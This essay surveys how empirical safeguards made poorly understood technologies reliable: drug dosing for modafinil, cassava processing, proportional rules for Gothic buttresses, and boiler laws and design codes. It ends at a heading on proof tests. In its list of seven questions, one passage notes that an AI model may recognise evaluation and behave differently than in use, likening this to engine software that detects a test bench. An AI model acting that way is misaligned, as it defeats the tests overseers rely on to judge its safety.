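# Empirical safeguards that made poorly understood technologies reliable

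## What it means to use a technology without understanding it

An empirical safeguard is a practice that limits harm through observation, safety margins or limited exposure, and it works whether or not anyone knows why the technology does. Doctors use one when they raise a dose in small steps and stop at the first bad reaction, and engineers use another when they build a boiler to withstand several times its operating pressure. For much of history, people had few other safeguards. Masons built Gothic churches without a theory of structures, and surgeons operated on patients under ether without knowing how it causes unconsciousness. Grant (2019) calls this pattern "efficacy sans mechanism" in *Drugs, Developed*. The companies that now release large AI models are in a similar position, since they can describe how they trained a model but often cannot explain why it gives a particular answer.

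The alternative is mechanistic understanding, which means knowing why something works well enough to predict how it behaves outside the range of conditions in which anyone has gathered data. Many people can say something true about why a technology works without being able to make such predictions. Mechanistic understanding comes in degrees, and the same understanding can be useful for some questions but not others.

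Modafinil, a tablet that treats excessive sleepiness from narcolepsy and some other causes, has been on the American market since 1998. The section on mechanism of action in its label, for instance Preferred Pharmaceuticals' *MODAFINIL tablets* (2022), begins, "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and it does not wake mice genetically engineered to lack that protein. It may therefore work by leaving more dopamine in those gaps. However, haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats but not the wakefulness that modafinil produces, and researchers have not yet reconciled these findings.

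The instructions for taking modafinil are nonetheless precise: 200 mg once a day, and half that for patients with severe liver disease. Neither dose came from a theory of wakefulness. The lower one is based on a study in which researchers gave the drug to nine people with cirrhosis and found about twice the normal concentration in their blood.

A company can get a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, without knowing its mechanism, provided it can show safety and some efficacy. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that entered clinical trials in the 1980s and whose mechanism is still unclear. The company does need evidence from patients. The federal rule on the labels of older drugs, the eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, requires "adequate and well-controlled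 studies" for each approved use unless FDA waives the requirement. If nobody knows how the drug acts, the company must state this on the label. It must also add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug is the cause. Under FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006), a company may list as contraindications (situations in which a patient should not take the drug) only "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". Some defenders of opaque AI systems have cited this arrangement as a precedent.

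The number of drugs in modafinil's position depends on whether one counts missing targets or missing mechanisms. A drug's target is the molecule in the body that it acts on. Earlier reviews estimated that 7% of approved drugs had no known target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. Those figures were too high. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) used software to predict drugs' targets from their chemical resemblance to other compounds, then checked the predictions against the literature. Most of the missing targets had already been published, and only 13 FDA-approved drugs were left without one. Knowing where a drug acts doesn't always explain how it works, though. Modafinil has a known binding site, but its mechanism is unknown. According to the same paper, 37% of first-in-class drugs still came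 from screens that look for a useful effect in cells or animals without starting from a target.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Sometimes people use a technology with no theory of why it works. Cassava, a starchy root and a staple for over 800 million people, contains linamarin, a compound that releases hydrogen cyanide when the plant is damaged. Indigenous peoples of the Amazon learned to make the root safe by boiling, fermenting and grating it, as *Cyanide Content of Cassava Food Products Available in Australia* recounts, long before any chemist had isolated cyanide. Chemistry later explained why grating helps. Linamarin is inside the plant's cells and the enzyme that breaks it down is in the cell wall, so tearing the tissue brings them together and the cyanide can escape as gas before anyone eats. *Konzo*, a review of the paralytic disease that poorly processed cassava can cause, reports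 that in gari, a common cassava product, one of the intermediate poisons is stable because the food is acidic, and it leaves only slowly even at 100°C. Making the gari less acidic removes it. A cook who didn't know the chemistry would probably just heat the gari for longer, which would help little.

People sometimes use a technology with a wrong theory of how it works. Pharmacologists accepted that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acts on histamine H1 and muscarinic receptors, proteins through which cells receive chemical signals, and the reference database DrugBank listed these as its targets. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues could find no experiment behind the claim. When they tested the drug, it inhibited none of those receptors by more than 16%, even at a fairly high concentration. It did bind to dopamine receptors, one of which is an accepted target for drugs against vomiting, and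 they thought this might be how it works. The mistake did not make benzquinamide any less effective against nausea, but it would have misled anyone who used the accepted targets to work out, say, which other medicines were safe to take with it. In that respect a wrong theory is arguably more dangerous than none, because people without a theory know to be careful.

Sometimes the theory is correct but too coarse to predict failure, as with modafinil's effect on other medicines. Laboratory tests show that modafinil weakly raises the activity of CYP3A, a group of enzymes that break down many drugs. Blood levels of those drugs should therefore fall, and they do, but by very different amounts. After four weeks on modafinil, women volunteers had 18% less exposure to a contraceptive hormone and 59% less to triazolam, a sleeping pill. In one transplant patient, a month of modafinil halved the blood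 level of cyclosporine, the medicine that stops the body from rejecting a new organ. Her doctors could not have predicted the size of that drop from knowing that modafinil was a weak inducer of CYP3A, and it was discovered only because somebody measured the level.

### What a safeguard can do without a theory

Empirical safeguards use measurements or safety margins in place of the predictions a theory would provide. Starting small limits the harm from a first mistake, which is why the FDA suggests label wording that directs doctors to start elderly patients on low doses of sedating drugs and observe them closely. Leaving a margin means building or dosing well short of the point where people expect harm, so that a modest error in locating that point does no damage. People can also watch for a warning sign, a measurable change that comes early enough for them to prevent a failure they don't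 understand. Copying what has worked keeps a new design close to conditions that earlier designs have survived. Reports from doctors and users after release reveal harm that short trials in small groups missed. If the other safeguards fail to prevent harm, recalling the product ends the exposure.

Each of these safeguards depends on some fact about the technology. Tasting cassava, for example, is a useful check only because the toxic compound linamarin is bitter. The answers to seven questions provide the relevant facts.

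1. Was there a mild setting to start from? A pilot can fly slowly before flying fast, and a doctor can give a tenth of a dose. The mild setting has to produce a weaker version of the same harm. If the harm appears all at once above some threshold, any number of safe trials below it will reveal nothing.

2. Did a warning sign come before failure? Cassava often gives one. Porridge made from flour that still contains linamarin tastes bitter, and *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* describes field tests in Mozambique in 2005 in which the bitterness went away once women had mixed the flour with water and left it in a thin layer, for two hours in the sun or five in the shade. The symptoms of poisoning are no use as a warning, because they typically start four to six hours after the meal. Some of the harm gives no sign that a parent would notice. In the Democratic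 Republic of the Congo, schoolchildren in areas where konzo is common show cognitive impairment even when they do not have the disease, according to *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*.

3. Did the technology change slowly enough to learn from? Two speeds matter here: how fast harm shows itself, and how fast new versions replace old ones. If a fault takes ten years to appear and a new version comes out every year, ten successors may share the fault before anyone hears of it. Growers who processed cassava in much the same way for generations had time to find out.

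4. Were failures independent and limited in size? A badly prepared root poisons one household. In September 2017 an outbreak of cyanide poisoning struck Kasese District in Uganda, and investigators linked it strongly to the flour of a single wholesaler, as *Outbreak of Cyanide Poisoning Caused by Consumption of Cassava Flour* reports. It was the familiar food with the familiar poison in it, but a shared supplier had joined many small risks into one large one. Independent failures teach people something at a tolerable price. Failures with a common cause tend to arrive together, before anyone has learned anything.

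5. Did the thing stay the same between test and use? Drought raises the amount of cyanide-forming compounds in cassava, and *Konzo* notes that the same variety can differ in toxicity from one growing area to another. The flour in the Ugandan outbreak may have come from Tanzania. A recipe that was safe for years has therefore passed its test on last year's roots. Drug trials have a similar weakness, since companies give the drug for a limited time to a relatively small and uniform group, and doctors then prescribe it to everybody else.

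6. Could it be taken back? Reversibility has two parts, getting the product back and stopping its harm. Modafinil does well on both. Its half-life in the body is about 15 hours, so less than 4% of a dose remains three days later. Konzo paralyses the legs for good, and throwing away the flour does not help a child who already has it. Even where withdrawal is possible, regulators do not reach for it often: FDA describes taking a drug off the market as something it does in rare cases, and more usually it changes the label or finds no reason to act.

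7. Did it behave the same when tested as when used? The product may not have changed at all, and the test may still mislead because the act of testing alters what the product does. With a root or a stone vault the point hardly arises. A car maker, however, can write engine software that recognises the test bench, and an AI model may recognise that it is under evaluation.

A good answer to one question about a technology does not make up for a bad answer to another. Cassava is used in a mild setting, tastes bitter and has a long history of use, but it still poisoned people in Kasese when the supply changed.

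### Survivorship bias

Historical evidence on these questions suffers from survivorship bias. Failed designs often leave no record, so a method can look more reliable than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that masons built 100 vaults by a rule of thumb, 40 of them fell, and only 4 of those collapses were recorded. A historian who counts what remains will find 60 standing vaults and 4 known failures, and will estimate a failure rate of 4 in 64, or about 6%, when the true rate was 40%. In general, if a share *p* of designs fails and a share *r* of those failures leaves a trace, the visible failure rate is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). This rate approaches zero as *r* does, even when *p* is high.

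The same thing happens with drugs. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues began with 1,382 approved drugs, a list that excludes every compound abandoned after it harmed animals or volunteers. Drugs with unknown mechanisms may have a respectable record partly because the worst of them failed in trials. That record reflects well on the trials, but it is poor evidence that not knowing the mechanisms was harmless. The history of cassava has the same gap, since nobody wrote down the recipes that people tried and gave up.

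Measuring how often a technology fails requires a register of every case, such as every boiler in service or every patient who entered a trial. The register must be started before anyone knows the outcomes. An inspector or a statistician can then use it to compare failure rates before and after a safeguard was introduced. Without a register, the survivors show that a method can succeed, but its failure rate remains unknown.

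## Gothic churches: building by proportion

From the twelfth century to the sixteenth, masons in western Europe covered the wide halls of Gothic churches with vaults, or arched stone ceilings, and many of these churches still stand. The masons could not calculate the forces in a vault, and engineers began to apply a scientific theory of structures to buildings only in the nineteenth century. Instead, a master mason sized each wall, pier and vault as a fixed fraction of the span, the distance the vault had to cross.

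The supports were the difficult part. The stones of an arch can fall only by forcing their neighbours apart, so an arch exerts an outward push, called thrust, on its supports. A Gothic church resists this thrust with buttresses, thick masonry piers that project from the outside wall. Where low side aisles flank the central hall, or nave, half-arches called flying buttresses carry the thrust over the aisle roofs. If the buttresses are too shallow, the thrust tips them outward and the vault collapses.

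### Sizing a church from its span

A German manuscript from the end of the Gothic period gives a rule for the choir, the eastern part of a church. As Huerta (2006) explains in *Galileo was Wrong*, the master set the wall thickness at a tenth of the choir's span and the buttress depth at three times the wall thickness. A choir 10 m wide would have walls 1 m thick and buttresses 3 m deep. To size the ribs and window bars, the master started from the wall thickness and drew squares inside squares, each turned by 45 degrees and about 0.71 times as wide as the one before.

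Another rule set the depth of a buttress using only a drawing of the arch. François Derand published it in 1643, although *Design and Analysis of Cross Vaults Along History* traces it to a lost treatise of 1546. The mason divides the curve of the arch into three equal parts and draws a straight line from one of the dividing points to the nearer foot of the arch. He then extends the line past the foot by the same length. The horizontal distance this extension covers is the depth of the buttress.

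For a semicircular arch with a span of 10 m, the line is 5 m long and makes an angle of 60° with the ground, so the buttress is 5 × cos 60° = 2.5 m deep, a quarter of the span. For a pointed arch of the same span, with each side drawn to a radius of 10 m, the depth is 10 × (1 − cos 40°), or about 2.3 m. A pointed arch pushes outward less than a round one, so a shallower buttress makes sense.

Other builders' rules gave similar answers. For the same 10 m span, the rule that the Spanish architect Hernán Ruiz set down in 1560 gives roughly 3 m, and the Italian Pietro Cataneo's proportions of 1567 give 3.3 m. Some of the difference comes from where the builder measured, since a buttress 3 m deep at the base can taper towards the top.

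Rodrigo Gil de Hontañón, a sixteenth-century Spanish master, replaced fixed ratios with arithmetic. He wrote formulas for the buttress and the pier that used several dimensions of the church. According to Sanabria's *The Mechanization of Design in the 16th Century* (1982), he does not seem to have derived them from theory. Gaetani and colleagues compared his buttress formula with Derand's rule, using the proportions of Salamanca Cathedral, whose nave is 13 m wide. The two agreed only for spans between 9 and 13 m. Below that range Gil's buttresses were deeper than Derand's, and they became proportionally more slender as the span grew.

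In *Geometry and equilibrium*, Huerta (2006) interprets this as a finer adjustment for the thin vaults of the late Gothic period. Gaetani and colleagues allow that builders may instead have used the formula only over a limited range of spans. If so, anyone who applied it to a 25 m nave would have been extrapolating beyond the spans on which earlier builders had tried it.

Masons built the great French cathedrals in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, before any of these rules were written down. They passed on their rules by word of mouth, mostly in secret, so the evidence that they used similar ones comes from the buildings. Huerta laid Derand's construction over the thirteenth-century Sainte-Chapelle in Paris and over Girona Cathedral in Spain, and the buttresses of both fit it well. Two buildings are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size.

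### How masons passed the method on

Cathedral designers first learned to cut stone. They rose from apprentice to journeyman to master, as Heyman describes in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, and a few outstanding masters then trained further in the design office before taking charge of a major work. By then they had seen many vaults built and probably some go wrong.

Masons kept the shapes constant largely by using templates. Columbia University's *Forces in the Cathedral* explains that at Amiens, in northern France, they cut piers, arches and window tracery to rigid wooden patterns. They laid the stones of each arch and vault over a wooden frame called centering, which they removed after a couple of months, once the mortar had set. Each arch therefore had its first full test within months of being built, while the masons were still there to see the result.

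Each finished church also served as a trial for the next. Gaetani and colleagues describe the builders as treating an existing building as a scale model of the one they planned. At Amiens the second master, Thomas de Cormont, kept to the forms of the first. The third, Renaud de Cormont, took over about thirty years after work began and introduced a glazed gallery and openwork flying buttresses in the upper parts. These were bold changes, but they affected only some parts of a building whose overall plan his predecessors had already fixed.

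### Why the rules worked

Jacques Heyman, an engineer at Cambridge, gave the modern explanation in the 1960s. He started from the fact that the stone carries far less than it could. A column of medium sandstone could rise to about 2 km before its own weight crushed the base, whereas the highest Gothic vault, at Beauvais in northern France, is 48 m above the floor. Even the piers that hold up a cathedral's central tower are stressed to less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength, and flying buttresses and the thin shells of vaults to about a hundredth.

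Masonry can still fail at the joints, because mortar offers little resistance to being pulled apart. A hanging chain is in pure tension, and Robert Hooke found in 1675 that the same curve turned upside down gives the path along which the stones of an arch can press on one another. Engineers call this path the line of thrust. The joints stay shut as long as the line passes inside the stone at every joint. Where it reaches the edge of the stone, the joint opens on the opposite side and the two stones turn about the edge like a hinge. An arch can stand with three hinges, but a fourth usually turns it into a mechanism that collapses.

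Heyman's method assumes that masonry cannot resist any pull, that the stone never crushes and that the blocks never slide. Under these assumptions he could apply the safe theorem, which engineers had developed for steel frames. If even one line of thrust balances the loads and lies entirely within the masonry, the structure will not collapse under those loads. The forces need not actually follow that line, which is useful because the real forces in an old church change with every small settlement of the ground, and nobody can measure them all.

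A semicircular arch shows how the theorem sets a minimum thickness. Let the centreline of the arch have a radius of 1, let its thickness be *t*, and let the stone weigh 1 per unit of length along the curve. The line of thrust tends to run too high at the top, too low about halfway down each side, and too far out at the feet. To keep it from leaving the stone on the inner side, place it as far out as possible at the top and at the feet. Balancing the turning effects of the weight and the thrust on half the arch then gives the horizontal thrust:

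*H* = π/2 − 1/(1 + *t*/2)

At a joint that lies at an angle θ from the top, the line crosses at this distance from the centre of the semicircle:

*r* = [*H*(1 + *t*/2) + 1 − cos θ] / (θ sin θ + *H* cos θ)

This distance is smallest at about 54° from the top. With a thickness of 0.12, it falls to 0.952 there, and the inner face of the arch is at 0.94, so the line stays within the stone. With a thickness of 0.08, it falls to 0.933 and the inner face is at 0.96, so the line leaves the stone and the arch falls. The two values are equal at a thickness of about 0.107, which is why Heyman gives the minimum thickness as roughly a tenth of the radius. Huerta states the same limit as about 1/18 of the span.

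A real arch has to be thicker than the minimum at which it could stand. The geometrical safety factor is the arch's thickness divided by that minimum, and Huerta gives 2 or 3 as typical values. An arch with a span of 10 m must be at least 0.56 m thick to stand, so a factor of 2 requires 1.1 m. Hernán Ruiz told builders to make an arch at least a tenth as thick as its span, which is 1 m in this case. He did not know the theorem, but his rule gives a factor of 1.8.

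Many Gothic vaults are thin, as little as 0.2 m for spans of 10 to 15 m. Masons could build them this thin partly because they packed rubble behind the lower parts of the vault, so the line of thrust could pass through the rubble there. In Huerta's example, filling the space behind a round vault to half its height lets the vault be a quarter as thick with the same geometrical safety factor. The thrust falls by nearly the same proportion, so the buttresses can shrink from about a third of the span to about a quarter, and the whole structure needs 40% less masonry.

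### Why size made little difference

In 1638 Galileo attacked the practice of design by ratio. He argued that a large structure, including a palace or temple, is weaker than a small one with the same proportions. His reasoning about strength was correct. If a mason makes a building *k* times larger in every direction, its weight grows with its volume, by a factor of *k*³, while the area of its piers grows by a factor of only *k*². The stress, or load per unit area, therefore grows by a factor of *k*, so doubling every dimension of a church doubles the stress in its stones.

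The line of thrust, by contrast, keeps its shape as the arch is scaled up. Its shape depends on the ratios between the forces in the arch, and those forces all grow by the same factor, *k*³. The line grows in proportion to the stone around it, so if it fitted inside the small arch it fits inside the large one, with the same geometrical safety factor.

Stress in an arch rises with its span and must eventually limit its size. Half of a semicircular arch with span *s* is about π*s*/4 long. If its stone weighs γ per cubic metre and the thrust presses on only half of the joint at the foot, the stress there is about γπ*s*/2, whatever the arch's thickness. For sandstone at 20 kN per cubic metre and a span of 10 m, this is 0.31 N/mm². The stone in Huerta's example crushes at 20 N/mm², and he allows it to carry a fifth of that, so the largest safe span is about 128 m. No Gothic nave came near this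 limit. In some of the heaviest historical bridges and churches he lists, the average stress is between 1 and 7 N/mm².

Masons could therefore use a small church or a block model as a fair test of a large church, whereas many technologies lack a mild setting that gives reliable information about the severe one. Huerta, in *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*, suggests that this advantage helps explain the remarkable progress of masonry between Roman times and the late Renaissance. Such tests are valid only for a structure under its own weight, because the effects of wind, earthquakes and soft ground do not scale in the same way.

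### Beauvais and Milan

At Beauvais, part of the choir vault fell in 1284, a little over a decade after the masons finished it. They rebuilt it with new piers between the old ones. Historians and engineers disagree about why the vault fell. Their explanations include the wide spacing of the original piers, wind that may have cracked the outer supports over several winters, and the slow shrinkage of mortar, which may have shifted weight onto shafts too slender to bear it.

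Crushing of the main piers is an unlikely cause. Huerta puts the average stress in them at 1.3 N/mm², less than in the piers of Hagia Sophia. If that figure is for the church as rebuilt, the stress in the original piers was higher, but even double would be only 2.6 N/mm². Columns in a church at Angers carry 4.4 N/mm².

The wind explanation has some support, because rules such as Derand's took no account of the height of the supports. This omission matters little for the push of the vault, since doubling the height of a buttress doubles the overturning effect of the push but also roughly doubles the buttress's weight. But a wall twice as high catches twice as much wind, at twice the average height above the ground, so the overturning effect is four times as great while the buttress is only twice as heavy. A builder who raised the vault and sized the buttresses by the span alone would have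 reduced his safety margin without knowing it. This doesn't prove that wind brought down the vault at Beauvais, but it shows one way in which the older churches were a poor guide to the new one.

Milan began its cathedral in 1386, and over the next fifteen years its master builders debated how high it should be relative to its width. Some wanted a cross-section based on a square or an equilateral triangle, following French models, while others wanted a lower one. Around 1400 Jean Mignot, a master from Paris, warned that the buttresses were too weak and should be three times as thick as the piers inside. The Milanese masters replied that pointed arches do not push on their buttresses, but in fact every arch pushes outward.

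Milan Cathedral nevertheless stands, with iron ties across its vaults to help hold the arches together. Mignot relied on a rule from another region and the Milanese on a mistaken theory, and neither side could settle the argument by calculating the thrust of the arches. Experienced masters could disagree this sharply because the rules only recorded what had worked elsewhere, and Milan was building with different stone and proportions.

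### The reappraisal of Heyman's theory

The theory that explains the rules also has limits. In *The Stone Skeleton*, which takes its title from Heyman's 1966 paper, Boothby and Coronelli (2024) checked his three assumptions against damage in real buildings. They accept his method for a first estimate but think engineers rely on it too heavily.

They object to the assumption about crushing because a hinge concentrates the whole force on a small strip of stone, so the stress there can be very high even though the average stress in the pier may be tiny. They show such damage in a small column at Milan and a flying buttress at Reims, and they think it may be a sign of danger to the whole structure, whereas Heyman had regarded local flaking at such points as harmless. They also found blocks that had slid against each other in Milan's arches, and they argue that low arches with a wall above them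 commonly fail by sliding when their supports spread apart.

Masonry also creeps, slowly changing shape under a constant load. Some of the vaults at Beverley Minster in England have sagged by more than 10 cm, apparently through both creep and turning buttresses. The safe theorem applies to a building's current shape, so an engineer who uses it on a drawing of the original shape may get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the deformed building.

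Some of the omissions make Heyman's method too cautious. A little tensile strength in the mortar, or the weight of a wall above the arch, can raise the load an arch will carry, by a factor of two in one study of bridges. Boothby and Coronelli's criticism therefore shows that one line of thrust inside the stone is not enough to establish that a damaged church is safe, not that Gothic churches are less safe than Heyman thought.

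In *The Masonry Vault*, a chapter in the latest edition of his book, Heyman (2025) still holds that a vault's behaviour depends on its final shape. He also distinguishes several types of crack, which can respond differently to unexpected loads such as a fire or the water used to fight it. This brings him somewhat closer to his critics on cracks, though they would put more weight on whether a crack is growing.

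### How safe was the tradition?

Huerta argues that builders could not have made churches that lasted for centuries by following an incorrect method. Survival alone is weak evidence because of survivorship bias. Mechanical analysis is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which churches survived. For example, Hernán Ruiz's arch has a geometrical safety factor of 1.8.

Mechanical analysis cannot show how often masons failed. Gaetani and colleagues treat the long survival of the rules as a kind of validation, but add that no one has done the statistical survey that could confirm it. Counting standing churches would mislead, because the successes would include Beauvais, whose vault fell, and Amiens, where the piers at the crossing of nave and transept were threatening to collapse within two centuries. Old buildings also stand because people look after them. *Technical Challenges in the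 Construction of Gothic Vaults* notes this even of the Pantheon in Rome, which has needed no structural reinforcement in almost 2,000 years.

Seeing only the churches that survived was less of a problem for masons than it is for historians. A mason who wanted a safe buttress could copy proportions that had stood, without knowing how many other buttresses had fallen. The method could fail if the church he copied was standing by luck, or if his own church differed from it in some important way.

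### What the method needed

The proportional rules worked for heavy masonry that carries mainly its own weight. Galileo's argument applies in full to a beam, which bends and can snap, so doubling every dimension would halve its reserve of strength. Modern training can lead engineers to make the opposite mistake with masonry. At the cathedral of Palma de Mallorca, the builders piled pyramids of stone on top of the vaults to steady the slender columns below. An engineer who thinks mainly about stress might remove that weight to relieve the columns, but Huerta warns that lightening a masonry building in this way can bring it down.

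The method also depended on slow change. A cathedral took decades to build, so a master could see how an older vault had behaved before he finished his own. When a vault fell, it damaged only one church, and masons elsewhere had time to hear of it. But creep and settlement could take centuries to become visible, so masons learned much less about them than about the faults that appeared when they removed the centering.

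Cracks were a warning sign for masons, but they did not always mean danger. When builders remove the centering, the supports of an arch almost always give way a little, so the arch spreads and cracks into a stable form with three hinges. Nearly every sound arch is therefore cracked. The signs of danger were a crack that kept growing or a column that leaned further each year, and somebody had to watch the same stones for a long time to notice them.

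## Steam boilers and long-span bridges: safety factors and design codes

Masons could copy a small church at a larger size because its stone was never close to crushing. Engineers had less freedom with steam boilers and iron bridges, because the metal in them is loaded to a sizeable fraction of its strength and the stress rises with steam pressure or span length. They allowed for what they did not know with a safety factor, which is the load at which they expect a part to fail divided by the load they allow it to carry. A rod that should break at 50 tonnes and is allowed to carry 10 has a safety factor of 5. Later they gathered these factors into design codes, written rules for dimensions, materials and inspection that designers must follow. The method worked well for boilers but several times worked badly for bridges.

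### Explosions on the western rivers

In the early nineteenth century the most notorious boilers in America were on the steamboats of the Mississippi and its tributaries. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. A team there worked from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994).

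The team showed that water in an overheated boiler does not split into hydrogen and oxygen. Some people at the time believed that it did, and that the hydrogen then exploded. When the team injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they injected. Others had expected the water to flash into vapour and burst the boiler. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

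A boiler that explodes at its ordinary pressure must have lost strength. On steamboats, these explosions happened mostly at or near the dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the crew kept the fire burning to save time on departure. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen knew that boilers low on water tended to explode, but not why. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a separate "doctor" pump, which kept the boilers full while the boat stood still.

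The Institute's findings reached few of the people who ran boilers, because only 500 copies of its report came out besides the version in its own journal. Congress passed a first safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and the boat owners paid them $5 a visit. A stricter law in 1852 required federal inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch (psi). Boats also had to carry safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

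To see whether the laws worked, Langlois and colleagues compared the number of explosions with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The rate of explosions per mile fell about tenfold between 1825 and 1852, before any effective regulation. Their figures imply that the number of explosions still rose from 4 a year to 16, because traffic grew about fortyfold. A writer in Scientific American, praising the 1852 law, recalled that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before it, which was true of the number of explosions but not of the risk to each traveller.

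After 1852 the rate dropped again. By the same figures, there were about 103 explosions in the eight years up to 1852 and 47 in the eight years after, although people travelled about 70% further. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate from 1853 to 1860 would have been about 2.7 times as high as it was. Langlois and colleagues give much of the credit to the yearly pressure test. They detected no effect from the 1838 law, whose inspectors had no such test to apply.

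Better equipment could explain part of the drop. Doctor pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends all spread shortly before 1852, and their sudden arrival could be mistaken for the effect of the law. The team tested for this by assuming the law had passed in other years, and found no significant drop for 1848 or 1850 and a weaker one for 1854 and 1856. That timing favours the law as the explanation, though the paper is a first draft and has only eight years of data after the change.

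### From insurance inspection to a design code

The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land, which outnumbered those on the water by hundreds to one, as Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained in 1869. Even on the water, a yearly test could miss a bad repair. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, overloaded with released prisoners of war, exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,500 people. Mechanics had just replaced a bulging piece of boiler plate with a thinner one. According to *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), a history of pressure vessel failures, the official inquiry blamed the combination of this repair and low water in the boiler.

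The following year the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut. It insured a boiler only after inspecting it, and the owner had to accept further inspections to stay insured. Because the company would have to pay for an explosion, it had a reason to inspect carefully, which the inspectors of 1838 had lacked. Hartford also counted explosions across the country. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* published its records for 1880, which list 170 explosions, 259 deaths and 555 injuries. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47.

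The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded that year, reports 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the next decade. By 1890 about 100,000 boilers were in service, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, so very roughly one boiler in 500 exploded each year. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, with a typical engine using steam at 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890. ASME issued a standard method for testing boilers in 1884, but the number of explosions kept rising.

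In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which was using it while a newer boiler was out of service. It shot up through three floors and the roof, and the building collapsed and burned. ASME counts 58 dead and 117 injured. An inspector had examined the boiler the previous December. Investigators blamed a hidden defect and found nobody criminally liable. Thomson points out that inspectors at that time could do little more than look at the metal, so they could not find a crack inside the plate or under a rivet.

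Another boiler exploded in December 1906 at a shoe factory in Lynn, also in Massachusetts. ASME assembled a five-person board to draft rules for the state, which enacted them in 1908. They were the strictest boiler law in the country. In 1911 ASME formed a committee to write a code that other states could use. The committee finished the first edition in 1914 and published it in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages. It defined the maximum allowable working pressure, set a minimum spacing for rows of rivets and stated how much steam a boiler's safety valves must be able to release.

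Some boiler makers and railway managers fought the code. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia boiler engineer, accused ASME of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. The opposition failed, and 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have since written parts of the code into law.

### How much of the fall the code explains

Boiler explosions in the United States had become so rare by about 1970 that Thomson describes the rate as effectively zero. They declined even though pressures rose from at most about 10 atmospheres in the nineteenth century to around 160 in modern power stations. It is hard to say how much of the decline the code caused.

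Several other things improved over the same period. Steelmakers produced more consistent metal, and welding replaced riveting, which had left holes where stress concentrated and corrosion could start. From the 1930s and 1940s, inspectors could look for hidden cracks with gamma rays, dyes and magnetic particles. Owners became stricter about keeping boilers within their rated pressure. Part of any fall in the number of explosions might also only reflect fewer boilers in use, as factories gave up making their own steam. Some of these changes reached manufacturers through later editions of the code, which makes their effects even harder to separate from the code's.

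A better test would be to compare states that adopted the code early with states that adopted it late, but neither Thomson nor ASME does this. The best statistical evidence for a boiler safeguard is therefore still the work on the 1852 steamboat law.

Fracture theory contributed little to the early improvement. In 1921 the British engineer A. A. Griffith showed how to calculate the size at which a crack starts to spread through a brittle material, but engineers did not use his work widely for decades, and until then they learned mainly from accidents.

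Modern figures are difficult to compare with Hartford's because they mostly cover much less serious accidents. ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* lists 23,338 accidents with boilers and pressure vessels between 1992 and 2001, or more than 2,000 a year, compared with 170 explosions in 1880. These accidents injured between 27 and 136 people a year, against 555 in 1880.

### How thick to make the wall

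A code uses a safety factor to set the thickness of a boiler's wall. In a cylinder of inside radius *R*, steam at pressure *P* pushes the two lengthwise halves apart with a force of 2*PR* per inch of length. Two strips of wall, each of thickness *t*, hold the halves together, so the stress in the wall, called hoop stress, is *PR*/*t*. Setting this equal to the highest stress the code allows, *S*, gives the minimum thickness, *t* = *PR*/*S*.

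The formula in ASME's code for pressure vessels adds two corrections:

*t* = *PR* / (*SE* − 0.6*P*)

*E* is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, so a perfect weld has an *E* of 1. The term 0.6*P* allows for the slightly higher stress at the inner face of the wall. *S* is the tensile strength of the steel (the stress at which it breaks when pulled) divided by the safety factor.

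Suppose the pressure is 200 psi, the radius 30 inches, the tensile strength 60,000 psi and *E* is 1. With a factor of 5, *S* is 12,000 psi and the wall must be 6,000 / 11,880, or about 0.51 inch thick. With a factor of 3.5, *S* is about 17,140 psi and the wall must be 0.35 inch thick, which saves 30% of the steel. The thicker vessel should burst at 1,000 psi and the thinner at 700, by the same formula.

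Real vessels can burst at lower pressures than the formula predicts. The formula ignores the stress that concentrates at corners and holes. The steel may be weaker than its maker thinks, and water corrodes it. Repeated changes in pressure can also crack it, a process called fatigue. If corrosion removes a tenth of an inch from both vessels in the example, the thicker one still has a safety factor of 4.0, while the thinner one has only 2.5.

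In a booklet on the design criteria behind the code, ASME (1969) explained that the ordinary rules did not require designers to calculate local stresses. The safety factor and some rules of detail, based on experience, covered them. ASME acknowledged that the extra margin "really reflected lack of knowledge".

### Proof tests and relief valves

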